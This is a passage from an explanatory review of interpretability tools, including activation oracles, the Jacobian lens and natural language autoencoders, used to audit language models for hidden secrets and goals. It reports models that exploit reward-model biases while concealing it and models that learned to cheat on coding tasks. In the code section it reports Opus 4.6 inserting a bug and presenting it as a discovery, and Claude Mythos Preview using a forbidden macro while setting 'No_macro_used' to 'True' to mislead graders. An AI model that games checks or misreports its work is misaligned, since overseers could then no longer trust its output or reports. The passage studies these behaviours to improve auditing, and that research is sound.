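where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that allow a closer reconstruction. Before this stage, both models learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Without this start, the verbaliser produced nonsense.

The finished autoencoders explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 30 to 40 percent after training on the summaries alone. Their explanations are several short paragraphs long, so they can connect ideas that a lens would show as separate tokens.

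### Auditing models with planted secrets

In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues built models with three kinds of hidden information, and Karvonen and colleagues used these models to test their own oracles. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a different secret word without outputting the word itself. Other versions of Gemma have information about the user's gender, but their outputs deny this. A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an extra, encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.

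The auditors asked the models directly for their secrets, and the models didn't reveal them. Karvonen and colleagues saved the activations from these exchanges and asked the oracle one question about them. It named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a method based on the logit lens, the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. For the encoded instruction, the scores were 59 and 52 percent.

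An auditor guessing at random from the list of 20 secret words would be right 5 percent of the time. The oracle had no list, so its 21 percent accuracy is well above chance, but it would still give an auditor the wrong word about four times out of five. The gender secret was easier, as expected with two possible answers. Even an oracle trained only on questions about instructions reached 91 percent, although the second-best learning rate gave 65 percent.

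Auditors can also look for a secret without using the model's internals, by writing the beginning of the user's next message, such as "The secret is", and letting the model finish it. This was the best of the methods that don't use internals for all three secrets. The oracle did at least as well on two of the secrets but worse on the third.

When a model isn't trying to hide anything, asking it can work far better than reading its activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on. The fine-tuned open models answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people correctly. Oracles that received only the activations from "My name is" and the person's name got about 14 percent right, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent. The information may not have been in those activations,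 since the model hadn't yet been asked about food or sports.

They also tested six models trained to give dangerous advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine. An auditing agent received a description of how each model's activations differed from the original's. With either the oracle or an older method, it scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject of the bad advice. Agents that could only question the models did slightly worse. Higher scores required evidence of broader misalignment, which most of the six models didn't have, so it's unclear whether any tool could have scored higher.

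### Auditing models with planted goals

A hidden goal is harder to put into one word. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to answers that recommend bottled water. It also learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

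Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to this model at the start of its replies. The tokens "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the top 25, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither token appeared on any prompt for a comparison model without the goal, and the logit lens did not show either token in the model with the goal.

This is good evidence that the planted goal left a trace, but it isn't yet a successful audit, because the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know them would have to pick them out from a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant". The auditor also couldn't tell from the two words that the model puts chocolate in recipes. An auditor with a clean model could compare its list with this one, which would make the unusual words easier to notice.

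Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a full audit of the same kind of model. They gave an agent access to their autoencoder's explanations and asked it to find the root cause of the misbehaviour. The agent succeeded more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that taught the model its goal. This is the stronger result because the agent had to work out the goal, not just confirm it.

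Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how a trace can mislead. They used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained first on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. When the model received ordinary requests for code, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the reply. The lens showed essentially none of these words in a clean model.

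However, many of these words already appeared after the first stage, before the model had practised cheating. They may therefore reflect a disposition the model picked up from reading, or just the subject of the documents, so "secretly" doesn't prove an intention. The signal did grow after practice and shrink after safety training, so it has some relation to behaviour.

### How to check a description

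Researchers can count a lie detector's missed lies and false alarms. They can't do the same for a free description, because nobody can list everything an activation might contain. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives as its reason for training a reconstructor that researchers can't directly check an explanation against the thought it describes.

An explanation that allows a good reconstruction can still contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on ordinary texts and checked the explanations' claims about what the texts said. Many were false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation got the theme right but mentioned a real chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that didn't appear in the passage.

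This pattern fits the training objective. If naming a specific chronicle moves the reconstruction towards "Korean history", the text earns a higher reward even when the chronicle is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those on a related theme did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

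They also looked for a hidden code between the two models, which would let a text carry information that human readers couldn't see. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their points caused only small losses, so the explanations seem to carry most of their information in their ordinary meaning.

Repetition is a better guide, since claims that appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. It is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two random guesses at a secret word will almost never agree, while two random guesses at a gender agree half the time. But neighbouring activations share most of their context, and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake across several explanations.

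All these checks use claims about the input text, which anyone can read. They can't test claims about what the model is thinking, which are the reason to use such a tool. Activation oracles have a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often give wrong answers, and they didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty.

A lens outputs separate tokens rather than sentences, but readers can still invent a story around them. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 layers, of which 14 usually have meaningful readouts. For a transcript of 1,000 tokens, listing the top 25 tokens at each position in those 14 layers gives 350,000 entries. Someone looking for signs of deception will probably find a few suspicious words in a list that long, whatever the model is doing.

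Changing the activation is a more demanding test. On the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", the Jacobian lens shows 21, 42 and then 49. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for 21 with the one for 63, the answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, became much more likely. When they swapped the direction for 42 with the one for 63, the model favoured 70, which is 63 + 7. If the directions only promoted their own tokens, both swaps would have made 63 more likely, so the model evidently used the inserted number in the remaining steps.

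Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with text. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to pick an odd number, but a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's explanation and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activation made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have worked by changing what the model represented about the reward.

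In other cases, a guess leads to evidence outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and the explanations repeatedly suggested that the user's real first language was Russian. Nobody could verify this directly, but it led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Guesses about hidden goals can be followed up in a similar way. For example, someone who suspects that a model is fond of chocolate can ask it for twenty recipes and check how many include chocolate.

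The existing benchmark for these tools shows how hard they are to compare without such evidence. Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent six transcripts and 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking, and had it judge each claim using one tool. On four transcripts, the agent did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the autoencoder, but it did clearly worse with the lens on the other two.

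However, the autoencoder has an advantage because the correct answers came from the earlier study of it. One claim was that the model represented a user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The lens showed no Russian words at that point, and the agent lost marks for saying so. The claim may well be right, since the model still answered in Russian after researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", but that doesn't establish when the model first represented the user as Russian. The agent also received the claims ready-made, and finding them would have been much harder.

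### Code and plans

Most internal evidence about long outputs concerns a single word or moment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the earlier carrot-and-rabbit couplet study on Opus 4.6. The explanations of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote them to be about a mouse and a house, then added the resulting difference to the activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, sometimes in clumsy lines. This confirms a plan for the last word, but not for the rest of the line.

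Gurnee and colleagues tested another extension of their method, the oracle lens, on code. It describes an activation with ten short phrases. One model proposes the phrases, a second turns them into directions, and the first is rewarded when a combination of those directions resembles the activation. While Claude Haiku 4.5 was reading a faulty function, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and the start of the error message that this would cause. These phrases describe the flaw specifically, but the model was reading code it had been given, not writing it. On average, the phrases accounted for only 31 percent of the activations' variance, after rescaling.

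In a few cases, the model itself was writing something dishonest. After failing to find a bug in an operating system's code, Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The Jacobian lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text contained any sign of deception. In another case, developers had told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to the autoencoder's explanations, the model was treating this variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

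These are selected examples, and the researchers already knew something was wrong with the output. The examples don't show how often the same words appear when a model writes honest code. In the experiment with the model that had learned to cheat, Gurnee and colleagues counted suspicious words in the readout but didn't match them to flaws in the code that followed, so an auditor would have learned that something might be wrong but not which line to fix.

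None of these experiments recovers a complete plan for a program or an essay before the model writes it, or finds a particular flaw that a model is about to hide in otherwise working code. A long plan may also not be fully available at any one position. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens at any comma, even counting all layers. A model can retrieve what it needs from earlier text, so it doesn't have to hold a whole plan at once. If it doesn't, a single readout would show only the current part.

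Some behaviour may not show up in the Jacobian lens at all. Models can break lines at the right length without any number for that length appearing in the readout, although the number does appear if someone asks them to count. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become automatic in the same way, and they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

With long outputs, auditors can at least examine the output itself. If it is code, they can run it, test it on unusual inputs and read the parts where the lens showed something odd. To test the readouts fairly, researchers would plant known flaws in some programs and none in others, then measure whether auditors find more flaws in the same amount of time with the readouts than with the code alone.
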